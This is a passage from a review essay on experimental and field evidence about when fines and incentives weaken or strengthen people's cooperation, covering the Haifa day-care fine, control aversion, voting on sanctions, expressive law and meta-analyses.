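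The published version of *A Fine is a Price* omits a centre where lateness hardly changed after a fine was introduced, which makes the result look slightly more consistent than it was. An early draft with the same title (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) includes this seventh centre with a fine, where late pickups went from 6.25 to 6.3 a week. The published article mentions two centres with incomplete records. With the seventh centre included, the average still nearly doubles, from about 7.8 to 14.9 late pickups a week.

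Fines for late parents do not always backfire. In Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town with 32 municipal centres, late pickups fell by almost 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced a fine. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, attribute the success to the town's approach. It consulted parents, stressed the trouble that lateness caused staff, made the fine proportional to the delay and to the parents' income, and kept the power to exclude a child. This doesn't settle which explanation is right for Haifa, because the town addressed both. Its message kept lateness from looking like a service for sale, and the threat of exclusion gave parents something worse than the fine to fear. When other researchers described the day-care situation in an online survey, respondents said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and showed little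 sign of feeling less obliged to be on time. But people may not predict their own lateness well.

The day-care studies are therefore good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but much weaker evidence that it does so by making people treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid. Testing that explanation requires data on people's values as well as their behaviour. A team of anthropologists and economists had both for 428 people in fifteen societies, ranging from Arctic, Amazonian and African hunter-gatherers to workers in Accra, Ghana, and American undergraduates. In one game, a player divided a sum of money with a passive recipient however he liked. In another, a third player watched the division and could pay to fine the divider.

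Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that the threat of a fine increased giving significantly in only two of the fifteen societies and reduced it significantly in four. In Accra, onlookers fined 41 percent of the dividers, yet giving was 30 percent lower than in the game without onlookers. The reasons for giving also appeared to change. Without an onlooker, Muslims and Christians gave 23 percent more than other dividers. With one, they gave less than 2 percent more. The divider's economic needs, such as the number of children to support, had about ten times as much influence on giving when an onlooker was present. Dividers behaved as if the fine had made the game a matter of money, to which religious teaching did not apply.

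Bad news about the sanctioner probably doesn't explain this result, because the onlooker was part of the rules and had not yet done anything when the divider chose. The order of the games is a more serious problem. Everyone played first without an onlooker, then with a recipient who could reject the offer, and finally with fines. By then people may have felt that they had given enough, or they may have learned to think strategically from the possibility of rejection. If half the participants had played the games in reverse order, the researchers could have separated the effect of the fine from the effect of the earlier games.

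Brain scans offer some further support. Li and colleagues, whose study Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also describe, scanned trustees in a game like Fehr and Rockenbach's. When the investor had threatened a sanction, trustees showed less activity in a region that was more active in people who returned more money, and greater activity in a region that researchers associate with weighing costs and benefits. This fits a shift from duty to calculation, but most brain regions take part in many kinds of thinking, so a scan is weak evidence of what someone was thinking about.

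### Resistance to control

People may also cooperate less simply because they dislike being made to do something they would have done freely. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, looked for this in a game between a "principal", who resembles an employer, and an "agent", who resembles an employee. The agent chooses how much to produce, at a cost to himself and to the principal's benefit. The principal first decides whether to leave him free or impose a minimum, which the experimenters had fixed at a low, medium or high level. A selfish agent would produce nothing if free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose it.

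According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 804 Swiss students took part, and more than half of the agents who faced a minimum produced no more than it required. Agents whose principals imposed no minimum produced more on average. When the minimum was low, principals who imposed it earned half as much as those who did not, and when it was medium they earned a third less. Most principals seem to have foreseen this, since fewer than a third imposed a low or medium minimum. Kosfeld and Falk found that the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall as the minimum increased. A high enough minimum guarantees the principal a good return however much the agent resents it.

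This minimum was a hard limit, not a sanction, so the result is an imperfect guide to fines. But the difference also strengthens the case for a distinct cause, because an agent who cannot pay to go below the minimum cannot treat it as a price.

Resistance to control is harder to separate from bad news about the principal. Most agents who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust as well as a restriction on their freedom. They were right about the distrust, because the principals who imposed the minimum did expect less of their agents. If an agent produces less because he feels insulted, he is reacting to the principal's opinion of him, and he might not mind the same minimum if a computer set it.

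Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Three repetitions of the low and medium conditions, with 364 participants in all, mostly found small hidden costs, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. The same participants' answers to questionnaires about imaginary workplaces did resemble those that Kosfeld and Falk had collected. Perhaps people object to control more readily when they lose nothing by objecting. Another experiment, in which the two parties could make informal agreements, did reproduce the hidden cost, but it disappeared when the minimum applied to both parties. This suggests that people mind being singled out for control more than having fewer options.

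Psychologists' studies of rewards are better evidence that autonomy matters in its own right, because rewards are less likely to signal distrust. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After the experimenters rewarded some of the children with a toy for helping, those children's rate of helping fell by 40 percent. Other studies found that close supervision and arbitrary deadlines reduce people's interest in enjoyable tasks, much as payment does. Deadlines and toys have little in common except that both give people a reason to act that comes from someone else. However, the toddlers may have helped less because they had learned to expect a toy and were disappointed when none came, rather than because they felt a loss of autonomy.

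### Losing the chance to look good

Some people cooperate partly because of what it shows about them. If a neighbour spends her Saturday clearing litter from the park, others conclude that she is public-spirited. But if the council pays her, or fines residents who stay at home, others can no longer be sure of this. In Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's economic model of this idea, an incentive makes a generous act look self-interested and so reduces the credit people get for it.

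Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give two reasons why observers might draw this conclusion. They may suspect that the person "did it for the money". This is plausible only if the payment exceeds what the act cost her, so the suspicion depends on the size of the incentive. Or they may assume that everyone looks after their own interests whenever there is an incentive, whatever its size. In the earlier model, the suspicion would tend to produce a marginal effect (λm) and the assumption a categorical one (λc).

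The first suspicion can offset much of an incentive's effect, as an example with invented figures shows. Of 100 people, 30 are generous and 70 are selfish. Each person loses 5 units by helping. The generous get 4 units of satisfaction from helping, and the selfish get none. If others are watching, a helper also gains a reputation worth 4 units multiplied by the proportion of helpers who are generous.

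With no payment, a generous person who helps in public gains 4 + 4 − 5 = 3, while a selfish person would lose 1. Only the 30 generous people help, so observers correctly take every helper to be generous. Now suppose each helper receives 2 units. If a helper's reputation were still worth 4, selfish people would gain 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, and all 100 people would help. But as selfish people join in, helping becomes weaker evidence of generosity, and its value as a reputation falls. Once 10 selfish people have joined, 30 of the 40 helpers are generous and the reputation is worth 3. Selfish people then exactly break even, so no more join, and the payment has added 10 helpers instead of 70.

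The same payment works better when nobody is watching. With no reputation to gain, even the generous would lose 1 unit by helping without payment, so nobody helps. A payment of 2 turns their loss into a gain of 1, and all 30 help. The payment would put people off helping in public only if they cared more about reputation. Someone who valued it three times as highly as the others would lose 3 units of reputation and receive only 2 units of money.

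Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested this difference between public and private giving. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 161 American students performed a task to raise money for a charity. Some also earned money for themselves, and some had to make their choices known to others. In private, payment increased effort. In public, students who worked for a good cause put in more effort when unpaid and substantially less when paid.

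A shift from seeing the task as a duty to seeing it as something with a price does not explain this pattern, because that shift should have reduced private effort too. Resistance to control does not explain it either, unless people mind control only when others can see it. Students with an audience may already have been working about as hard as they could, which could explain why payment failed to increase their effort, but not why their effort fell.

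In Mellström and Johannesson's experiment, payment put women off giving blood unless they could pass it on to charity. The loss of the good signal may also explain this result, since a donor who gives the money away can show that she did not do it for the money. But both experiments concern rewards, and a fine may affect reputation differently. People who comply when there is a fine get less credit for it, but those who still do not comply may look worse than they would without one, because even a fine did not change their behavior.

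### What each cause requires of the person

Each cause works only on someone with particular abilities and concerns, and each suggests a condition under which the harm should disappear.

| Cause | What the person must do or care about | When the harm should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news about the sanctioner | Work out the sanctioner's aims or expectations from the sanction, and care whether the sanctioner is fair or trusting | When the person knows that the sanctioner did not choose the sanction |
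| From duty to price | Be able to treat the same choice as a matter of duty or of cost, and take the sanction as a clue to which applies | When the person still sees the act as wrong, even if they can afford the fine |
| Resistance to control | Value making the choice freely, enough to give something up for it | When the person has freely accepted the restriction |
| Losing the chance to look good | Care what observers think of their character, and expect them to give less credit for an act that carries an incentive | When nobody can see what the person does |

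For bad news about the sanctioner to weaken the motive to cooperate, the person's goodwill must also be directed at the sanctioner. In Fehr and Rockenbach's game, the investor who imposed the fine was the one who lost when the trustee returned less. A driver who thinks badly of the city council that fines him for speeding has no obvious reason to care less about pedestrians. A person who cooperates to signal good character could be her own audience, if she judges her character by what she does. In that case privacy would not remove the harm to her motive, although the increase in private effort in Ariely, Bracha and Meier's experiment suggests that other people's opinions mattered more there.

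Gneezy and Rustichini's alternative explanation for the day-care result assumes much less about people than any of these causes. It requires only that the parents were unsure how the centre would respond to lateness and treated the fine as evidence. Someone with no social preferences could do that, so a rise in violations after a small fine does not by itself show that people had any goodwill before the fine.

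## When do sanctions strengthen the motive to cooperate?

A sanction that avoided all four of these harms would leave people's goodwill unchanged. Some sanctions have gone further, raising cooperation by much more than the change in payoffs can explain. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes observe that this effect, called crowding in, seems to be more common in games with several players. One likely reason is that people in groups often hold back because they expect little cooperation from each other, whatever they think of the sanctioner. Many would do their share if they thought the rest would too, and a penalty that applies to everyone can make that easier to believe.

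### Rules that people choose

Legitimacy is the degree to which people subject to a sanction believe that the rule and its enforcer deserve to be obeyed. One way to get it is to let them vote. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) tested this with 102 Swiss students, who played a public goods game once in groups of three. Each student had 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which paid every member half a point for each point in it. A student who contributed all 20 ended up 10 points worse off than if she had contributed nothing. A fine of 14 points for contributing less than everything was enough to make a selfish student contribute, but a fine of 4 was not. The experimenters set the fine for 42 of the students, and the other 60 decided it by majority vote within their groups.

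| Average contribution, as a share of the maximum | No fine | Fine of 4 | Fine of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested prediction | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Experimenters decided | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Group voted | 22% after rejecting the fine of 4, 15% after rejecting the fine of 14 | 64% | 96% |

Selfish students would contribute nothing with or without the mild fine, so any increase it produces must come from a motive other than self-interest. The increase was small enough to be chance when the experimenters imposed the fine, but contributions were far higher when a group had voted for it. We can learn little about crowding in either direction from the severe fine, since self-interest alone predicts full contributions under it.

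Tyran and Feld conclude that a yes vote works as a commitment to cooperate, which reassures conditional cooperators. Students expected the other two members to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the fine, and about 95% if both had. Students who expected more also gave more. The effect does not seem to arise because groups that vote for a fine contain more cooperative people. When the mild fine passed, students who had voted against it contributed 68%, slightly more than the 62% from those who had voted for it. When it failed, the figures were 23% and 17%. The published version of the study, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), keeps the commitment explanation.

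On this account, the vote only had to reveal what the voters intended, not make the fine more legitimate. The procedure may also have exaggerated the effect, because each student wrote down a contribution for every possible number of yes votes before learning the result. Seeing the possibilities side by side could have suggested to students that the number of yes votes should affect how much they gave.

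Selection is a worse problem in evidence from outside the laboratory. Tyran and Feld cite a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, where maintenance was better if farmers said that most of them had helped make the rules. But villages that can agree on rules may be better at maintaining canals anyway. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) separates these two explanations. In the experiment, 276 students at Brown University played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs drawn from groups of four. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 60 and left the other with 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 to 48. A computer then determined at random whether the votes counted. If they didn't, it also determined at random whether the fine was introduced, and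 the students knew which had happened.

Everybody had voted, so the researchers could compare people who wanted the same thing and got it in different ways.

| Cooperation in the first round with the fine | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Cooperation was 55 percentage points higher in groups that had voted for the fine than in groups that had voted against it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to differences in who was in the groups, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it. In groups without a fine, cooperation did not depend on who had made the decision.

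A second set of sessions tested whether the vote mattered only because it revealed how many others wanted the fine. The computer imposed the fine on most groups and told some of them that at least two members had voted for it, which is all that students in the original sessions could infer from winning a vote. Yes-voters who received this message cooperated 62.5% of the time, well short of 82%. Knowing how others had voted therefore seems to account for only about a fifth of the effect. The groups that split two against two allow the cleanest comparison, but their result is less clear. Their cooperation over the ten remaining rounds averaged 52% if the group's own vote had introduced the fine and 44% if the computer had, but only eleven of these groups faced a fine.

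This experiment rules out selection better than Tyran and Feld's does, but it provides weaker evidence that social preferences changed. With the fine in place, even a selfish player does best to cooperate if she is at least 94% sure that her partner will. A collective decision could give her that confidence by leading everyone to expect cooperation, without making her care more about anyone. Alternatively, the vote may have done no good, and students may have resented having their votes ignored.

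In *The Democracy Effect*, Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019) lend some support to the idea that expectations matter. They reanalysed the Brown data with a simpler method and again found an effect, of 13 points. They then asked 216 students at the University of York to add up numbers for either a flat £8 or 25 pence per correct answer, and let some groups of three vote on the scheme. Groups that had voted for the piece rate got about 48 sums right on average, compared with 41 in groups that had it imposed, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the fact that better adders voted for the piece rate. Each student's pay depended only on her own work, so she had no reason to consider what the others would do. But the task also gave students no way to cooperate, so the vote could not have raised their scores by strengthening a motive to cooperate.

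### Prices and prohibitions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which someone pays to do something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. This distinction helps explain why similar fines can have opposite effects. A driver who feeds a parking meter has done nothing wrong, but one who blocks a fire hydrant and pays the fine has still broken the law, even if the fine is no more than the meter would have charged. *Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2008) points out that economists who study law have traditionally ignored this difference and treated every sanction as a price. Legal scholars who hold an "expressive" theory of law think that a law also changes behaviour by declaring what people ought to do. If the parents in Haifa had seen their fine as a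 sanction in Cooter's sense, it might have reminded them of a duty.

*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) tested whether the declaration has an effect of its own by varying it while keeping the incentive fixed. At the University of Siena, 108 students played a public goods game in groups of six, and each student had 20 tokens. The instructions required a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session. Each player had a one-in-twelve chance of being inspected, and an inspected player lost 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for each token above it. Inspection therefore returned an average of 0.1 tokens for each extra token contributed, whatever the minimum was. The player's own share of the public good returned another 0.3 tokens. Since each token contributed returned only 0.4 tokens in total, a selfish player would contribute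 nothing in any session.

| Tokens out of 20 | Minimum of 0 | Minimum of 4 | Minimum of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 8.3 | 9.4 | 15.1 |
| Expected contribution of others | 9.4 | 8.7 | 14.7 |
| Contribution averaged over every level that others might give | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.6 |

The high minimum made students expect more of each other, which alone would make conditional cooperators give more. The last row holds those expectations fixed, using students' statements of what they would give if the others gave nothing, one token, two tokens and so on. For the same contribution by the others, students offered more when the minimum was higher. Galbiati and Vertova take this as evidence that the obligation changed how much people wanted to cooperate as well as what they expected.

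There are other possible reasons for the difference. With a minimum of 0, the incentive could only be a reward, but with a minimum of 16 it was a penalty for most choices, and people tend to dislike losing a token more than they enjoy gaining one. The students may also have been trying to please the experimenters, who had told them what to give. Each minimum had only one session, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the rule.

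This design shows only what an obligation adds to an incentive. To learn what an incentive adds to an obligation, the same two economists varied both in an experiment with 210 Italian students. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, stating an obligation raised contributions, and it raised them more when backed by a weak incentive. A stronger incentive added nothing further, and without a stated obligation even the stronger one had no effect. In *How Laws Affect Behavior*, Galbiati and Vertova (2014) call obligations and weak incentives complementary. The incentive may have shown that the obligation was serious, which a token penalty can do about as well as a larger one. In the terms of the earlier model, this would be a positive categorical effect (λc), with little or no crowding in at the margin. Obligations do seem to need some support, since *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public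 Good Games* (2008) reports that when students played repeatedly, a stated minimum slowed the decline in contributions but did not prevent it.

López and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with 180 Colombian fishermen. A fine raised contributions, but a high fine raised them no more than a low one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think these fines, like the low fines Cardenas studied, had their effect by reminding participants that the choice was a moral one.

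A French experiment suggests that moral language can also make a sanction's effect fade. Groups of four played a public goods game in which players were charged 0.3 tokens for each token they kept, too little to make a selfish player contribute. When the experimenters presented this charge as a sign of what was good for the group, contributions rose and then fell back. When they presented it only as a change in price, the increase lasted. The proposed explanation is that telling people what they ought to do makes it more obvious when others don't, which discourages conditional cooperators. If so, moral language helps only where most people will act on it.

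Bénabou and Tirole's *Laws and Norms* (2011) gives another reason why a law might influence people beyond its penalties. Lawmakers often know more than any one citizen about what the community values. The penalties they set reveal some of this knowledge, so people learn how others are likely to judge them. The earlier example of 30 generous and 70 selfish people showed how payment can spoil the credit for a good deed. But the paper's model also implies that a penalty can make people's reputation matter more where good behaviour is already common, because people there may care less about earning credit than about avoiding disgrace.

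Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 10 are callous and always break a certain rule, and 40 of the other 90 break it for convenience. Only one rule-breaker in five is callous, so breaking the rule is weak evidence of callousness. A fine then persuades 35 of the 40 to comply. Now 10 of the remaining 15 rule-breakers are callous, so anyone seen breaking the rule looks much worse than before. Those who comply look no worse, because all the callous people still break the rule. Rule-breakers now face greater disgrace as well as the fine, which might persuade some of the last five to comply.

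### Assurance about other people

Nearly all of these results involve expectations about others. A sanction that makes people expect more cooperation can have an effect out of proportion to its size. Tyran and Feld give the example of litter. Some people would never drop litter, others stop out of respect for a law against it, and others stop when they see that the streets are clean.

Suppose that, of ten households on a street, two never litter and two will stop if littering becomes illegal. The other six will stop once they see enough households keeping the street clean. The first needs to see four, the second five, and so on up to nine. Without a law, only two households keep the street clean, which is too few to persuade any others. A law raises the number to four, which persuades a fifth household, then a sixth, and so on until nobody litters. Two households stopped because of the law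 and six because of their neighbours. A researcher who knew only that the fine was too small to deter a selfish person would struggle to explain such a large effect.

This is an unusual kind of crowding in, because nobody's values have changed. The six households were always willing to keep the street clean if a condition was met, and the law ensured that it was. Economists would say the law changed their beliefs and not their preferences. The practical consequence for a sanctioner is the same as in other crowding in, since the sanction achieves more among people who are willing to cooperate than among people who are not.

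Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi tried to isolate assurance from other reasons to respond to a penalty. Their participants cooperated more when other group members would be punished for free riding, even though this left the participants' own payoffs unchanged. Fear of the penalty or of disgrace for breaking a rule that applied to them cannot explain the increase. But they might have taken the punishment of others as a sign that free riding was wrong, in which case the effect would have come partly from the moral message.

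A later experiment by Cettolin and a co-author found no such effect. They forced some members of a group to contribute. The other members correctly expected those people to give more, but did not give more themselves. Perhaps people match contributions only when they see them as a sign of goodwill. A forced contribution shows no goodwill, but one made under threat of a fine may, because the contributor could have chosen to pay the fine instead. Or perhaps the free members saw that the group would get a decent contribution anyway and felt less need to add to it. In either case, convincing people that others will comply isn't enough to make them contribute more.

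Assurance may also explain why restraint faded in the Colombian groups that had voted down the fine but lasted in those that faced one. In a group without penalties, a player angry at someone for taking too much can respond only by taking more herself. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that even a small fine relieves cooperators of the need to retaliate in this way.

### Disapproval and publicity

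In many public goods games, individual players can pay to fine each other, and free riders who are fined usually contribute more afterwards. They may do so only to avoid further fines. To test whether they also have other motives, Masclet and colleagues let some players impose fines while others could only send each other between 0 and 10 points of disapproval, which cost the recipient nothing. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that, among 140 American and French students, fines and disapproval points raised contributions to similar levels.

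Shame is a natural explanation for the students' response to disapproval, because a selfish player has no direct reason to respond to it. But many of the students played with the same people every round, so they may have taken disapproval as a warning that the others were about to stop contributing. In another experiment, 602 Zimbabwean villagers heard each other's contributions read out and could criticise them, and contributions rose. These villagers had to go on living together, so they too may have acted out of self-interest, to protect their reputations.

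Xiao and Houser studied the effect of publicizing a penalty in a public goods game with 72 American students. The experimenters, not the other players, sometimes inspected a round and imposed a weak penalty. In the private version, only the person punished learned of it. In the public version, the whole group learned of the inspection and the size of the penalty, but not who was punished. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, the private penalty crowded out cooperation and the public one promoted it.

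Since the public penalty was anonymous, it cannot have worked by exposing individuals. It may have reminded everyone of a shared standard, which a private deduction from one person's earnings does not do. It may also have reassured cooperators that free riders were being fined. Or players who kept hearing about inspections may simply have thought about them more, and so overestimated their own chance of a fine.

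López and colleagues' experiment with fishermen suggests that exposure matters too. Average contributions rose substantially when the researchers revealed a randomly chosen player's contribution to everyone, but did not change when they privately reminded a player of the harm that low contributions did to the group. However, these fishermen, like the Zimbabwean villagers, might have worried about what would happen after the game.

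### When people punish cooperators

Peers can also punish the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 places around the world. Discover magazine reports that without punishment, players first contributed between 8 and 14 of their 20 tokens, depending on the place, but the average fell to about 5 over time. The researchers then let players pay to punish each other. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that this raised contributions, but that in many countries players earned less on average than they had without punishment.

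One reason was that some players punished those who had contributed the most. This "antisocial punishment" was more common in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that punishment by peers benefits a group only where strong norms make the person punished feel ashamed rather than resentful. In an American experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, free riders contributed more after being punished, but high contributors contributed less.

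Sixteen places is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their civic norms, so the correlation may have another cause. Some of the antisocial punishment may also have been revenge, since a player who was fined without knowing by whom could reasonably suspect the high contributors. Still, peer disapproval seems to depend on norms that already exist, which limits its use as a remedy. Tyran and Feld draw a similar limit for voting. A law is most likely to pass if it agrees with what people already believe, so their results suggest that voting is unlikely to create new norms.

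### Punishing for profit

Fehr and Rockenbach's trustees reacted worst to fines that backed greedy demands, which suggests that people care why someone is punishing them. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, investigated this in nine experiments, four of them preregistered. They let third parties punish players for their treatment of each other, and paid some of these punishers for doing so. They concluded that punishment undermines cooperation when the punisher has a profit motive.

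A preprint with the same title reports that when punishment was profitable, cooperation fell at once and stayed lower even if the punishments were those that would best support cooperation. Punished players distrusted the punisher and came to think that everyone in the game was supposed to look after themselves. Players who stood to gain from more cooperation still chose versions of the game with paid punishers, and earned less as a result. They apparently thought of payment only as a way to get more punishment. *Incentivizing Punishment Collapses Cooperation*, a conference summary, reports a total of 4,914 participants across eight experiments, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

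People seem to know that payment makes a punisher look bad, at least when they are doing the punishing. *Material Benefits Crowd Out Moralistic Punishment* reports four experiments with 1,495 American adults. In one, a bonus for punishing unfair offers cut the share of people willing to punish almost in half. In others, participants judged punishers who accepted money to have worse character. A large enough payment restored people's willingness to punish.

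Players' self-interest could also explain the fall in cooperation. A punisher who earns money from every punishment has a reason to punish everybody. If players expect that, cooperating no longer protects them, and they might as well defect. This would explain why cooperation fell at once, before anyone had seen how the paid punishers behaved. It would also explain why cooperation recovered in *Incentivized punishment destabilizes cooperation*, an earlier version of the preprint, only when the experimenters made it explicit that punishers would earn money solely for punishing in ways that helped the group. That announcement removed the suspicion about the punishers' motives as well as their reason to punish cooperators.

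Cooperation stayed low even when the punishments were fair, which counts against this explanation, although players who had seen a few fair punishments might still have expected unfair ones later. A cleaner test would guarantee to every player that nobody could punish a cooperator, and then compare paid with unpaid punishers. If cooperation were still lower under paid punishers, their motive would be the only remaining explanation. The answer matters to anyone who would keep the fines they collect, including a platform that fines AI agents, because guaranteeing that no fines will be unfair is much easier than proving a good motive.

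## How large and how lasting are the effects in people?

Sanctions have weakened cooperation in many experiments and strengthened it in many others. Researchers have counted these experiments and pooled their results to estimate the average effect. They have also observed what people do after an incentive ends to learn whether the effects last.

### Counting experiments

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes looked for every economic experiment that allowed a test of separability. The fifty experiments in their survey had more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries. They class 31 percent as showing crowding in and most of the rest as showing crowding out.

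The figure of about two in three is a poor estimate of how often incentives weaken social preferences in general. Researchers chose these games because people's choices in them affect others, so players had goodwill that an incentive could change. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that little can be inferred from the results about how incentives affect shopping or the cleaning of hotel rooms. A count also gives slight and large effects the same weight, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes had no measure of crowding that they could compare across games. Experiments in which the effects of incentives and social preferences added up may also have been harder to publish.

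The crowding-in category includes some studies that are not clear cases of crowding in. One found that, among fifteen small-scale societies, people in those with more market trade made more generous offers to strangers, but nobody in that study introduced an incentive. In another, stipends had no detectable effect on volunteer firefighters who cared about their public image, which is a sign of crowding out, if anything. The survey is good evidence that separability often fails where social preferences matter, and that it can fail in either direction, but the 31 percent figure is not an estimate of how often each kind of failure happens elsewhere.

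### Pooling results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more favourable to sanctions. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 comparisons from 76 papers, 37 of them unpublished. On average, punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and reward by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. With an effect of 0.70, a typical person who faces punishment cooperates more than about three quarters of people who don't face it.

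*The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior* (Shen, Cai and Wu, 2025) pooled 130 effects from 10,289 participants in studies where an outsider could reward, punish or compensate the players. Punishment had an average effect of 0.80 standard deviations, and stronger interventions had larger effects.

These averages are compatible with widespread crowding out, because they measure the effect sanctions had, not the effect they would have had under separability. Irlenbusch and Ruchala's high bonus had a much smaller effect than predicted, but it would still count as a success in a meta-analysis. A fine large enough to make cooperation profitable can have a big positive effect even on people who have lost all their goodwill.

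Some sanctions also backfire, which an average doesn't show. Shen and colleagues took two effects from Xiao and Houser's experiment with private and public penalties, one of −0.71 and one of 0.35. Their estimates of how much effects vary within and between studies imply that about one monetary intervention in ten makes people less helpful, if the variation follows a bell curve.

Balliet and colleagues included only games in which each person earns more by not cooperating but everyone earns more if all cooperate. They excluded trust games, so their average leaves out the experiments by Fehr and Rockenbach and by Houser and colleagues, in which the threat of a fine did harm. That average is therefore a better guide to fines that protect a shared resource than to fines that an investor uses to secure her own return.

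The meta-analyses offer only weak evidence about why some sanctions work better than others. Balliet and colleagues found that incentives worked better when they cost something to administer. They suggest that someone who pays to punish a free rider shows concern for the group, which would fit Alam and Rai's finding that people distrust punishers who profit. But Shen and colleagues found little difference between interventions that cost the third party something (0.80) and those that did not (0.70). Balliet and colleagues also found no evidence that punishment by an authority works less well than punishment by fellow players, though they had expected this because people tend to trust the powerful less. Studies that differ in who punishes, or at what cost, usually differ in other ways as well, which could hide or mimic an effect.

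### Evidence from outside the university laboratory

Governments and charities sometimes pay farmers and other land users to protect forests, soil or water. If these payments destroyed people's own reasons to conserve, the land could end up worse off once the payments stopped. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who use such resources made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation and did not harm it after they ended. However, people made these decisions in games, and Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that flaws in the experiments make it uncertain how far the result applies to real payment schemes.

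*Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (Lancker, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) tested separability more directly in an experiment in rural Senegal. The 2,058 participants received money and decided, in two separate games, how much of it to donate to a public good. In one game, they also received a private benefit that grew with their donation up to a threshold and then stopped growing. Above the threshold, donating an extra unit cost and earned the same amount in both games. People who gave more than the threshold without the incentive therefore had no material reason to give less with it, but they gave 13% less on average.

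This design is one of the cleanest tests of separability because it doesn't require calculating what a selfish person would do. The fall was largest among the most generous donors, as we would expect if an incentive removes a proportion of a person's values rather than a fixed amount. Chance could produce a similar pattern, because people who give unusually much in one game will tend to give less in another. Lancker and colleagues reply that chance would work the same way whichever game came first, whereas the fall was especially large when the incentive came second. People may also have taken the threshold as a guide to how much was enough, and those who met it in the first game may have kept it in mind during the second, so that their two donations differed little. Separability would still fail, but because people had revised their idea of a proper donation, not because giving had become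 less satisfying.

Blood donation, where the modern dispute began, now provides some of the most favourable evidence for rewards. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review that relies mainly on field studies, rewards such as T-shirts, gift cards and time off work have increased donations in several countries without attracting more donors whose blood is unsuitable. Niza and colleagues pooled only randomised studies and found no clear effect. The rewards in the IZA review were a mild test of Titmuss's fear, because donors could easily take them as thanks. Most were gifts rather than cash, and the American Red Cross usually gave them to everyone who turned up, including people who did not donate.

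When only certain blood drives in northern Ohio offered rewards, part of their gain in donations came from neighbouring drives that offered none, and some donors changed the date of their donation to collect a reward. The gain at those drives therefore overstates the increase in total donations. A sanction could similarly lead people to move their misconduct to a place where nobody fines it.

IZA World of Labor suggests that studies find harm from incentives mainly when participants are asked what they would do or know that researchers are watching, because people like to appear unselfish. This may explain some of the survey results on blood donation, but not the day-care result, which came from records of when parents arrived.

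Field evidence on penalties is scarcer. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite two hospital cases. In Norway, fines meant to shorten hospital stays lengthened them, while in England a policy designed to make hospital managers feel pride or shame greatly shortened stays. We can't infer much about motives from either case, because many people in a hospital influence when a patient leaves.

### How an effect could outlast the incentive

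A sanction's effect can outlast it if people learn different values while it is in force. Economists call motives learned this way endogenous preferences, as opposed to state-dependent ones, which change with the situation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the difference with their own diet. They ate far more pasta while living in Italy than they had at home, and only their diet after they returned would show whether their tastes had changed or they had just been following local custom.

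In Hwang and Bowles's model of learning, a population has two types of people. Civic-minded people contribute to a public good at a cost to themselves, and self-interested people do not. People occasionally reconsider which type to be, and are drawn to the type that earns more and to the type that seems more common. Schools, families and religious organisations also convert some self-interested people into civic-minded ones.

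An incentive to contribute has two opposite effects in this model. It raises the earnings of civic-minded people, which encourages others to copy them. But it also makes them harder to recognise, because, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, it makes contributing look self-interested. The share of people who seem civic-minded is

p̃ = p(1 + Λc·D + Λm·s)

where p is the true share, and D and s again stand for the presence and the size of the incentive. Λc and Λm are zero or negative, and they measure how much each of these distorts what onlookers believe.

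Suppose that 60 people in 100 are civic-minded, Λc is −0.25 and Λm is zero. Once there is an incentive, only 45 seem civic-minded. People who like to follow the majority then believe that most people are selfish, and some become selfish too. If this effect outweighs the attraction of higher earnings, the incentive reduces the number of civic-minded people. Removing the incentive would correct the mistaken belief, but civic-mindedness would recover only as people gradually reconsidered. The potential loss is greatest where people conform strongly and where many are civic-minded, since more people can then be mistaken for selfish.

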